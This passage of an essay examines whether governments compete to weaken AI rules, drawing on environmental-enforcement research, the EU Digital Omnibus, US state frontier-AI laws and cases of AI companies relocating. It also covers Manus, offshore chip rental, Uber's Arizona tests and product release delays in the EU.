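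Copying makes races hard to detect, because two states that cut inspections in the same year may be competing or may just have had the same idea. Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, looked for a difference in how states respond to each other. The study compared each state's annual enforcement of federal air, water and hazardous waste rules from 1985 to 2000 with enforcement in the states it competed with for investment.

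Suppose a state inspects 10 percent of its factories each year. One competitor inspects 6 percent and cuts that to 4, while another inspects 14 percent and raises that to 16. A state that fears losing factories cuts its inspections in response to the first competitor but ignores the second, because factories already have a reason to prefer its own laxer enforcement. A state that merely copies its competitors responds to both. Konisky found that states clearly responded to their competitors, the strict ones as well as the lax ones.

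Similar tests on other measures gave different results. Woods (2006), in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, studied surface mining and found the one-sided pattern, with states adjusting their enforcement only when it was stricter than their competitors'. Fredriksson and Millimet used manufacturers' spending on pollution control and found the reverse, with states following stricter competitors and ignoring laxer ones. Levinson tested whether competition increased after the Reagan administration gave states more control in the 1980s and found no convincing sign that it had. Konisky (2007), in *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition*, calls the findings "decidedly mixed".

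More years of data have since strengthened the case for a race to the bottom. Konisky had not found the one-sided pattern in the shorter record. In *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, Konisky and Woods examined 35 years of state enforcement on surface mining and air pollution and found robust evidence of it. In mining, the pattern was stronger under Republican presidents.

These researchers mostly studied enforcement, where a state can be lenient without changing any law. States have also competed through legislation. Many have barred their environmental agencies from setting stricter limits than federal law requires, and Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, found that economic competition between states helped these bans spread. AI has no comparable federal standards for states to enforce, so a race to the bottom could appear in the statutes themselves,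 or in bills that never pass.

Konisky expected states to compete hardest if their economies were small, slow-growing, heavily polluting or full of industries that could easily move. Only size seemed to matter, and the evidence for that was modest. The political scientist Kathryn Harrison, whom Konisky cites, suggests asking whether a company's threat to leave is credible, how much its departure would hurt, and how much political damage weakening the rule would do. California would suffer badly if it lost a frontier developer, but a developer that moved to Texas might still have to obey SB 53, which makes a threat to leave less credible.

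Enforcement statistics can't show what officials were thinking, so Konisky also surveyed senior staff at state environmental agencies. *Regulator Attitudes and the Environmental Race to the Bottom Argument* reports that they were sensitive to how their decisions affected industry. In a doctoral thesis, *Regulatory competition and the politics of environmental enforcement*, Konisky combined the survey with the enforcement data and concluded that some states weaken enforcement under competition while others strengthen it.

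### The dispute over Delaware

The best-known argument about regulatory races concerns company law. In 1974 law professor William Cary attacked Delaware's role in the race and called for national standards of corporate governance, according to an archived encyclopedia article, *Race to the bottom*. Cary thought that states competing for incorporations would favour managers, who choose where to incorporate, over shareholders. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company whose managers could cheat them, so managers have a reason to choose law that protects investors.

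Robert Daines tested this in 2001 and found that Delaware companies were worth more than similar companies incorporated elsewhere, which supports Winter's view. Guhan Subramanian later found the advantage only among small companies, and only until the mid-1990s. Neither result settles whether Delaware's law is good.

Even if Winter is right, the argument doesn't carry over well to AI. Shareholders can protect themselves by paying less for shares in a badly governed company. But someone harmed by a cyberattack that an AI model carried out may never have dealt with the model's developer, so the developer's share price may not reflect that person's losses.

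### Three possible reasons for a weaker rule

A government that weakens an AI rule may fear losing companies, as in the game between two governments. It may instead be giving in to lobbyists or to another government, or it may have concluded that the rule was badly designed. These reasons often overlap, since lobbyists commonly argue that companies will leave.

Public speeches are poor evidence of why a government weakened a rule, because "competitiveness" can mean fear that companies will leave, pressure from lobbyists or foreign governments, or officials' own second thoughts about the rule. Records from before the decision are better evidence. If officials feared departures, there should be estimates of how many companies would move, or memos comparing the rule with a rival country's. If they were responding to lobbying or foreign pressure, there should be meeting logs, and drafts that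 changed after somebody asked for the change. If they had second thoughts, there should be complaints from the people applying the rule that date from before the lobbying campaign.

### The EU's Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act, on 19 November 2025. Members of the European Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). National governments gave final approval on 29 June.

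The Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as toys and lifts. The amendments also soften companies' duty to train their staff about AI and move machinery largely out of the Act and into its own safety law.

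Some of the changes make the Act stricter, such as a ban from December 2026 on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The postponement covers only high-risk systems. Developers of general-purpose models still have to meet their own set of duties, so the delay did little to ease the rules for work on frontier models.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay mainly to a lack of preparation. Technical standards for compliance were late, and so were the national authorities that would check companies. Compliance had also become more expensive than lawmakers expected. Andrews, in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*, reported that some countries had no lead regulator as deadlines approached. On this account, lawmakers doubted the timetable more than the rules.

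Competitiveness was a motive too. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, traces the package to the Commission's plan to reduce regulatory burdens and to a report by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister. Draghi had warned that heavy regulation could put EU companies at a disadvantage to those in other blocs. But the Act also binds sellers based abroad, so the delay helps American companies as well as European ones. The worry seems to have been more about European companies' costs than about where they were based.

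Foreign pressure to weaken the AI Act is well documented, but its effect isn't. Shortly before the proposal, the Financial Times reported that EU officials had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on changes to the Act (Nolan, *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act amid pressure from Trump*, 2025). The Commission told Nolan that it remained fully behind the Act. Meta and Alphabet had urged a pause for months, and the American government had warned against measures that could provoke trade tensions, according to Reuters' *EU weighs pausing parts of landmark AI act* (2025). European technology groups also wanted a pause, according to Semafor's *EU mulls AI Act pullback to catch up in AI race* (2025).

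Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million in 2025 on influencing EU technology rules, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*. *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026), by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compares the Commission's wider package, which also covers privacy law, with what the industry had asked for. According to The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026), seven of eight major changes align closely with the positions of large technology companies.

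A law that matches a lobbyist's request doesn't prove that the lobbying worked. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, asked for fixed start dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, and the final law uses both. But the Commission had already proposed those dates as the latest possible ones, with an earlier start if the standards were ready. Industry also lost some arguments. Telecommunications groups didn't get the full year they wanted between the standards being in place and the rules starting. The Commission had proposed that companies no longer register systems they judged not to be high-risk, but lawmakers kept a simplified version of the requirement.

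Missing standards can't explain the whole package. The Commission estimated that its proposal would save businesses and others up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of that, €222.75 million, would come from dropping companies' duty to train their staff about AI, a duty that doesn't depend on technical standards. Regulators' lack of preparation probably explains the timing of the delay, but competitiveness and lobbying better explain why the Commission added so many other changes.

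Minutes of the talks with American officials would help to test this, especially if they show what the Americans asked for and whether a delay was already in the Commission's drafts. Progress reports from the standards bodies would show when officials knew that the original date was unrealistic. A full comparison of the alternatives would also help, but the Commission never published one because it decided that the amendments were technical and didn't need a separate impact assessment.

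Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act overregulates, calls the changes more cosmetic than real, and argues that the EU has only gained time. A government competing to attract AI companies would presumably have offered them more permanent changes.

### Washington, Colorado and London

American federal policy has turned against state AI laws. In 2025 Congress considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on them. Then in July the administration's AI Action Plan recommended limiting AI funding for states with burdensome rules, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. An executive order in December created a task force to challenge state laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light-touch national law that would override "cumbersome" state ones.

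The federal government is trying to stop states from passing strict AI rules, which it would have no need to do if states were competing to have the weakest ones. The administration says it fears that the United States will lose its lead to China, which could happen without any American company moving there. AI companies also asked for federal preemption, so lobbying is another plausible cause. The task force will have to say in its court filings which state laws it objects to and what harm they do.

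The administration's opposition to regulation has limits. After Anthropic's Mythos model reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself in April 2026, the White House considered making developers prove that such models were safe before release, but the order it issued in June set up only a voluntary scheme. CSIS attributes the change in attitude to the model's capabilities. Competition with China hadn't eased, which suggests that alarming evidence can push a government towards stricter rules even when it thinks it is in a race.

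Colorado shows how hard it is to separate a government's motives for delaying a law. The state adopted a broad law on high-risk AI in May 2024. In his signing letter, Governor Jared Polis worried about its effect on technology companies in the state and asked for a national approach instead. In August 2025, legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. The December executive order came too late to have caused this first delay, and the letter suggests that fear for local business predated any federal threat to funding. Testimony and rejected amendments from the 2025 session would show whether legislators shared that fear or couldn't agree on a better text.

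Britain has not weakened an AI law, but a government can also compete by declining to pass one. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September 2026. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, and Britain hopes to secure them in a compact among G20 countries. A government might choose this order because it feared losing companies by acting alone, or because it thought a British law could do little about dangers arising elsewhere. The government's reply to the committee, and any internal estimate of how many companies a bill would drive away, would help show which concern mattered more.

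### Three states that tightened

Three large states passed laws on frontier AI while the federal government was trying to restrain them. All three laws require developers to publish a safety framework, assess the dangers of their models and take steps to reduce those dangers.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
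| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Independent audit | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used one | Optional, with the same disclosure | Required every year from 2028 |

New York largely copied California's thresholds for training computation and annual revenue, but its reporting rules are stricter. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), though California's deadline is shorter for the most urgent cases. New York's law is laxer in one respect, since it does not protect whistleblowers.

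Illinois went further than New York and California. Its law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). New York's original bill required outside evaluation, but the requirement met fierce opposition and was left out of the signed law. California's legislators added a similar requirement in July 2025 and removed it before the final version.

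This sequence doesn't look like a race to the bottom. New York and Illinois compete with California for technology companies, yet they matched or exceeded most of its rules. Imitation seems a better explanation than a race to the top, because the laws share so much of their structure and a state is unlikely to attract developers by auditing them. New York may also risk little by being strict, since a developer couldn't escape its law just by moving an office to New Jersey.

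William Magnuson's *The Race to the Middle*, an article on American federalism, argues that states often choose mainstream rules because companies want familiar ones and because similar rules work better together. It adds that staying close to the mainstream reduces the risk of federal intervention. Most of this fits AI, though the federal government has threatened the states anyway.

CSIS notes that the most demanding proposals failed, while modest ones close to what companies already do became law. Its clearest example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed duties on companies that supply computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and none of the laws that followed includes the shutdown requirement. The EU's rules still cover more models and more kinds of harm than any of the state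 laws.

A count of the laws that passed would therefore show steady tightening but miss what lawmakers gave up. All three causes may have contributed to the veto of SB 1047. OpenAI had predicted that engineers would leave, and other companies had lobbied hard against the bill. Newsom also commissioned an expert report that stressed transparency, and the lighter SB 53 followed a few months after the report was published. Newsom could have commissioned the report to justify a decision he had already made, so correspondence from his office before the veto would be better evidence of his reasons. Lobbying disclosures and the dates of amendments could show who asked for the audit requirements to be removed.

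### Utah's prescribing pilots

Some governments attract AI companies by offering supervised exceptions to existing rules. In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The state already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for people with chronic conditions. Nolla's system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026).

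Oversight loosens in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect, reviews decisions for the next 400 afterwards, and then checks only a weekly sample. The first two stages should catch common mistakes but could miss rarer ones. If the system made a serious error for one patient in 100, at least one error would almost certainly appear among the first 500 patients. If it made one for every 1,000 patients, there would be about a 60 percent chance of seeing none. That may be acceptable for acne cream, but much less so for a drug that can kill.

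Utah may have relaxed its rule to attract health companies, or because it decided that a doctor's visit is unnecessary for a mild skin condition. The company's application and its agreement with the state would show what each side asked for. The records should focus on jobs and rival states if officials mainly wanted investment, or on patients who struggle to see a doctor if officials doubted the old rule.

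Utah can waive only its own rules, so the pilot doesn't let Nolla prescribe in other states. The pilot would become part of a race if other states loosened their prescribing rules to win such companies back. If they instead waited for the results and adopted what worked, they would be imitating Utah, which would probably be useful.

### Shopping among EU sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product under a regulator's supervision before selling it. The AI Act requires every EU country to set one up, and the Digital Omnibus moved the deadline from August 2026 to August 2027. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) warns of "sandbox arbitrage", in which companies choose the country whose regulator reads the Act most favourably.

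In the EU's single market, one lenient regulator can affect every member country. Suppose one country's regulator accepts a company's bias tests for a hiring tool, while another's would require twice as many. The company can go to the first regulator and then sell the tool in all 27 countries. Governments have some reason to be accommodating. Ahern notes that countries are setting up sandboxes early partly to attract AI businesses. Research on earlier sandboxes for financial technology found that venture investment tended to rise when they were introduced, though this is only a correlation.

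Companies may have less to gain from shopping for a friendly regulator than this suggests. National sandboxes under the Act can't relax its legal requirements, and completing one doesn't create a presumption that a product complies. A friendly regulator can interpret the rules helpfully, but a regulator in another country may still disagree. Participation is voluntary, and Ahern thinks some companies may stay away because they worry about confidentiality.

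Ahern's warning predates most of the sandboxes, so it is a prediction about how companies will behave. Once the sandboxes are running, the most direct test would be where companies apply. If a regulator accepted tests that others rejected, and companies with no staff or customers in its country then kept applying there, that would be good evidence of shopping among regulators. The regulator's internal guidance would show whether it was lenient to attract companies or understood the Act differently.

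The Digital Omnibus gives the Commission more power to set common rules for how the sandboxes operate. It also lets the EU's AI Office open a sandbox for some systems, including those that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. Officials must define that sandbox's scope so that it doesn't overlap with the national ones, which should give companies less opportunity to play one regulator off against another.

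## How easily can AI development move?

Some parts of AI development can move abroad quickly, while others would take years. A developer can copy data and finished models to another country within hours or days, and can rent computers there if a provider has spare chips. Engineers take longer to move, and data centres hardly move at all. Companies have moved several of these parts in recent years, but rarely because of AI safety rules. More often they wanted investors, chips or customers.

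### Legal seats

A company's legal seat is the place whose company law governs it, and changing it is mostly legal work. Suechting explains in *Company Redomiciliation* that some jurisdictions let a company move there as the same legal entity, keeping its contracts, assets and history.

Mayer Brown (2026) lists well-known companies that have changed their state of incorporation since mid-2024, including Dropbox, Roblox and Coinbase. Most went to Nevada or Texas, which some consider friendlier to companies than Delaware. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz moved its main business to Nevada and complained of growing uncertainty in Delaware's courts. These companies were choosing between systems of company law.

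German startups often make an American company the parent of their German one, which lawyers call a Delaware flip. Orrick's *U.S. Listings For German Scale-ups* (2026) lists attracting American venture capital as one reason. Osborne Clarke's *Quick bite US Flips* adds access to American stock markets and an easier sale to an American buyer. Tax can be an obstacle, and Orrick says it is the main reason companies rarely flip just before going public.

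Langdock, a Berlin startup that sells businesses access to AI models, moved its parent company from the United States to Germany in September 2026. According to Steiger's *Langdock wieder unter deutscher Flagge, aber wer kontrolliert das KI-Startup?* (2026), an American company had owned all of the German company that runs the service. A new German holding company then took over those shares. Euronews' *Why this fast-growing German AI start-up is moving its parent company* (2026) calls the move "highly unusual" and puts its cost in the millions.

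Langdock moved towards the EU's strict AI rules, seemingly for commercial reasons. It advertises the new structure under the slogan "From Europe, for the World" and hopes to become a European rival to the big American cloud companies. It also plans to invest in its own data centre, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Start-up Langdock verlegt Sitz nach Deutschland* (2026). Steiger points out that the service still runs mainly on American infrastructure. The same German company still operates it, so the move changed very little besides the owner. Codesphere, a cloud company from Karlsruhe, has made the same switch, according to its law firm YPOG.

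### Warnings of an exodus

Corporate flips, in which a startup becomes a subsidiary of a new foreign parent, make it hard to count how many companies have left Europe. Until September 2026, a list of headquarters could have shown Langdock as American, although a German company ran its service.

The best-known count of startups leaving Europe comes from Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. It found that close to 30 percent of the European startups founded between 2008 and 2021 that grew to be worth over $1 billion had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. The AI Act can't have caused most of these moves, because it only came into force in August 2024. The count also includes startups outside AI, and it is limited to the most successful ones, which had the most to gain from American investors.

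The AWS survey of European startups is weaker evidence because it measured only intentions. A useful study would count each company's engineers by location before and after a new AI rule, and compare AI companies with startups the rule didn't affect.

Executives' warnings haven't been a good guide so far to whether companies will leave. OpenAI hinted in 2023 that it might leave Europe, but has since opened offices in Dublin, Paris and Munich. Nobody could test its warning about California's SB 1047, because the bill never became law. California later passed SB 53, and OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco, though leaving might not have freed them from that law.

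Europe also has few frontier developers to lose. Yasmin and Sophia note that the region has produced few frontier models and depends on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. If many European startups left, Europe would lose jobs and investment, but relatively little of the most dangerous work would move abroad.

### Staff, and what happened to Manus

An AI laboratory can change owners without its researchers moving. Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014 and kept it there. Moving researchers takes months because they need visas, homes and often jobs for their partners. Some will refuse to go, and a frontier developer can't easily replace them, while its rivals would readily hire them.

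A small AI company can move abroad quickly if it is willing to leave most of its employees behind. Manus makes an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as booking travel. *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon, 2026) reports that its parent, Butterfly Effect, started in Beijing and announced in July 2025 that it had moved to Singapore. The company closed most of its Chinese operations and cut jobs, according to *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (China Money Network, 2026). The Chinese press reported at the time that it had about 120 staff in China and that about 40 core engineers would go to Singapore.

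Gordon suggests two likely motives for Manus's move, both related to American rules. The United States largely bars investment in Chinese AI, and its Treasury had reportedly looked into an earlier funding round that included the Silicon Valley firm Benchmark. A Singaporean company might also get advanced Nvidia chips more easily. The Next Web's *China would not let Meta keep Manus* says more firmly that the company moved to make foreign fundraising easier. Neither article gives AI safety rules as a reason.

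At first the move seemed to succeed. Meta completed its purchase of Manus in late December 2025 for around $2 billion, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). On 8 January China's commerce ministry said it would check whether the deal complied with Chinese laws on export controls, technology transfer and outbound investment. In March officials summoned two of the founders, who lived in Singapore, to a meeting in Beijing and then barred them from leaving China, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026).

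On 27 April China's economic planning agency ordered the companies to undo the sale. Tom's Hardware's *Meta cuts Manus off from its internal systems* calls this the first time Beijing had forcibly reversed a completed cross-border AI acquisition. The agency claimed jurisdiction even though Manus had moved its headquarters and core team.

Meta complied. In August, Manus announced that it was becoming independent again and warned that some users could lose their data, according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). China then planned to lift the travel ban, and the chief executive told employees he would soon return to Singapore, according to *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*, from Hong Kong's 信報財經新聞. In October, the parent company raised more than US$500 million. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) names Boyu Capital and IDG Capital as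 the lead investors, with Tencent among the others. China Money Network reports that Manus now plans to hire in China and abroad.

Manus had moved abroad partly to raise money from foreign investors, but it ended up relying heavily on investors with close ties to China. Even after Manus's founders left, the Chinese government could still summon them and threaten whatever the company had left behind. Gordon expects other Chinese founders to respond by setting up abroad from the start.

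### China's draft export controls

China may soon have a more specific way to stop such departures. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas, but not giving foreigners access to it through a website, app or programming interface. It would therefore restrict moving a model abroad much more than selling access to it there. A Chinese developer could keep serving customers in Brazil from computers in China, but might need a licence to put the same model on its own servers in Singapore.

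The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and it simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance while they wait for the final list, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

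Redwood Research argued that an American president could stop a frontier developer from leaving the United States. If that is right, and China adopts its draft, the two countries with the most AI computing power will both have strong legal powers to keep developers at home. The relocation view would then apply best to countries without such powers, such as Britain.

### How bitcoin mining left China

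China's crackdown on Bitcoin mining in 2021 was an unusually good test of how fast computing can relocate. Bitcoin miners use specialised machines to compete for new coins by solving a mathematical puzzle. Chinese provinces began closing mines in late spring, and the central government imposed a national ban in September. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated each country's share of the network's computing power before and after.

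| Share of bitcoin computing power, percent | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46 | 0 | 21 |
| United States | 17 | 35 | 38 |
| Kazakhstan | 8 | 18 | 13 |
| Russia | 7 | 11 | 5 |

The network lost 38 percent of its computing power in June and had recovered by around the end of the year. The American share doubled in four months. Some owners shipped their machines abroad, and other companies installed new ones to take advantage of the gap.

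Some miners probably kept working in China even when Cambridge's data put the country's share at zero. Cambridge relies on miners' internet addresses, which miners can disguise. China's share jumped back to 22 percent in September, which suggests that many miners had stayed and hidden their location until they felt safer. The ban had driven only part of the industry abroad. Kazakhstan soon became less welcoming too, because its grid couldn't cope with the new demand. In January 2022 the grid operator cut off power to the miners.

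AI training would be much harder to move. A mining machine of that period drew about 3 kilowatts, needed only a modest internet connection and worked independently of other machines, so an owner could unplug 500 of them and restart them in a shed beside a Texan power station. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. A single rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips costs about $3 million, draws around 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. Unlike the mining machines, it is also subject to American export controls.

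Building somewhere new is slow and expensive. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion. Elon Musk's xAI got its first Colossus data centre in Memphis running in 122 days in 2024, but it started with an empty factory and brought in gas turbines for extra power. Huang said such a project would normally take three years to plan and another year to get working.

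Running a finished model is closer to mining, because a company can spread the work over many ordinary data centres, with separate groups of chips handling different users' questions. If a country banned a particular AI service, the service could probably reappear abroad about as quickly as the miners did.

### Chinese developers and chips abroad

A developer can rent chips in another country without building anything there. For years, Chinese companies that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them in data centres in Malaysia or Indonesia.

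The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there, and they planned to train a model and take it home. In November 2025 the newspaper reported that an Indonesian telecoms company had bought about 2,300 advanced Nvidia chips for roughly $100 million and that a Shanghai startup used them. The same month, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in Southeast Asia, and that offshore training had increased after Washington restricted another Nvidia chip in April.

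This is the clearest case of frontier training moving in response to a rule. The move took months, and the companies kept their headquarters and most of their researchers in China. They moved training to get computing power because an American rule restricted their access to chips, but they showed no sign of wanting to avoid China's own AI rules.

The United States acted against this practice in November 2026, when its licensing rule for data centres that serve Chinese companies took effect. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. Even then, Moonshot evidently expected to keep releasing models. The rule may also be hard to enforce, because data centre owners have to know who their customers really are, and a Chinese company could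 rent through an intermediary in a third country.

A developer that rents its chips can move a training run abroad for much less than it would cost to move the company. For example, renting 50,000 chips for 90 days at $2 per chip per hour costs $216 million. If chips abroad cost 10 percent more, moving the run adds about $22 million, compared with the $60 million that the developer in the earlier example paid to move its staff and computers. A rule that applied only to training runs could therefore drive the runs abroad even if the company stayed.

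### Austria's invitation to Anthropic

In June 2026 Austria urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*). An American order had just led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models, which showed Europeans how easily they could lose access. The proposal came from a government worried about its supply of AI, and Anthropic remains an American company.

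The proposal reverses the usual argument about havens. *You Can’t Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* (Toma, 2026) describes how the proposal's supporters presented Europe's stable, predictable law as an attraction. A developer that fears sudden orders from its own government might prefer a place with stricter rules that change less often.

Toma, a business consultant, doubts that moving would give Anthropic much independence. Even if the company moved its offices, employees and legal seat to Vienna, it would still need American chips and cloud computing. American companies supply around 70 percent of Europe's cloud market. The US government could stop Anthropic's work by cutting off either the chips or the cloud computing, so Europe would have to build far more computing capacity of its own before it could offer real protection.

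### Data and the place of training

Data is easy to move. A training set of 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) takes up about 60 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer in 13 hours. A finished model with a trillion parameters might take up 2 terabytes and transfer in less than half an hour. Video files are larger, and five petabytes of them would take about 46 days on the same connection, which helps explain why some data has been carried in suitcases instead.

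Laws can keep data in a country even when it is technically easy to move. The EU restricts transfers of personal data to countries with weaker protection. China also limits what personal data can leave. According to the Financial Times, this meant that Chinese companies training their main models abroad still had to do some work in China, such as customising models with Chinese clients' private data.

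A country's copyright law normally applies only within its borders, so it too can influence where developers train models. Under the High Court's ruling in Getty Images v Stability AI, a British company can train a model on computers abroad and bring it into the UK without importing an infringing copy, provided that the model doesn't store the copyrighted works. Getty's appeal could change this.

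In November 2025, a week after the English judgment, a Munich court reached a different result in a case that the German music rights society GEMA had brought against OpenAI. It found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of well-known German songs and that this counted as copying. The facts differed, because the English judge had found no stored pictures in Stable Diffusion. But if a model does contain copies, they are still in it when it is brought into another country, so training it abroad gives much less protection.

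AI developers also face copyright risk in the United States, where courts decide case by case whether training is fair use. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) contrasts two rulings from 2025. In one, a judge held that Anthropic could train on books it had obtained legally, but could not keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. In the other, a judge rejected the fair-use defence of Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' legal material to build a competing product.

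European law lets developers mine works they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out. A developer that moves its training from Europe to the United States exchanges this known restriction for the risk of a very large lawsuit. If it sells the model in Europe, it must still have a policy for respecting opt-outs and publish a summary of its training data. Copyright probably influences where some companies train, but they gain less by leaving Europe than it may appear.

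### Uber's road tests in Arizona

Uber is the clearest example of a company moving AI work to avoid a safety rule. In December 2016 it put self-driving cars on San Francisco streets without the state's testing permit, which cost $150 and required companies to report crashes and each time a human had to take over. Uber argued that it needed no permit because a person was always monitoring the car. California cancelled the registrations of Uber's 16 cars, and the next day the company loaded them onto trucks bound for Arizona. Arizona required no such permit, and its governor, Doug Ducey, publicly welcomed Uber and mocked California's regulation.

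In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. The board blamed the inattention of the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, and listed Uber's poor safety procedures and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors.

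Stricter rules might not have prevented Herzberg's death. California required a trained driver in the car but didn't check whether the software could recognise somebody crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber also obtained a California permit in March 2017 and resumed testing there, so it could apparently operate under the rule it had left the state to avoid.

California's reporting requirement could still have made a difference, because Arizona didn't collect figures on how often humans had to intervene. The New York Times reported after the crash that Uber's cars in Arizona were having trouble averaging 13 miles between interventions, while Waymo's cars in California averaged about 5,600. Companies count interventions differently, but a regulator would have found it hard to ignore a gap that large. Ducey suspended Uber's tests about a week after the crash, so Arizona tightened its rules once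 its own residents were harmed, even though it had been a haven for testing.

### Ranking the parts by mobility

From easiest to hardest to move, the order is roughly as follows. The times assume that no government steps in.

| Part | Time to move | Main cost | What holds it in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished models and data | Hours to weeks | Network capacity or hard drives | Privacy law and export controls |
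| Road tests | Days to weeks | Transport and a local team | The need for suitable roads and a willing government |
| Training on rented chips | Weeks to months | Any difference in rental prices | The supply of chips abroad and export controls |
| Legal seat | Months | Lawyers and tax, sometimes millions of dollars | Tax and investors' preferences |
| Staff | Months to years | Relocation pay and the loss of people who refuse | Families, visas and rival employers |
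| Data centres | Usually years | Up to $60 billion per gigawatt for a replacement | Power supply, buildings and chip licences |

Training on rented chips is easier to move than a company's legal seat because a developer can start a run abroad without asking its shareholders or settling a tax bill. But only a few places have enough chips for the largest runs. A developer that can't find enough has to wait for someone to build a data centre, which makes frontier training about as hard to move as the data centre itself.

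Governments can change which parts of AI development move most easily. A British developer could send a finished model to Singapore in half an hour, while a developer in Beijing might need a licence first under China's draft rules. Manus's engineers reached Singapore within months, but two of its founders then spent much of 2026 unable to leave China.

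## What AI companies do with products in strict markets

Keeping a product out of a strict country is usually cheaper than moving its development elsewhere. AI companies have repeatedly withheld products from Europe, but they release most models there and in the United States at the same time, and many of the withheld products arrive within months. Privacy and competition law seem to explain far more of the delays than AI law does.

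### A count of 375 releases

The best evidence comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a June 2026 study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation. The researchers listed 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They checked whether each model reached the EU and the UK later than the United States, or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

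Of the 375 releases, the four companies delayed or withheld 11 percent (about 41) in the EU and 7 percent (about 26) in the UK. The dataset contains 68 delays and non-releases, so it seems to count a model twice if its developer held it back from both markets. The researchers tentatively name regulation as the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases. In nine others, the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power, missing languages or a product that wasn't ready.

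The biggest legal obstacle was data protection law, especially its limits on training with personal data. In the EU, that law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Models that handle images, audio or live video faced more trouble than text-only models. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything.

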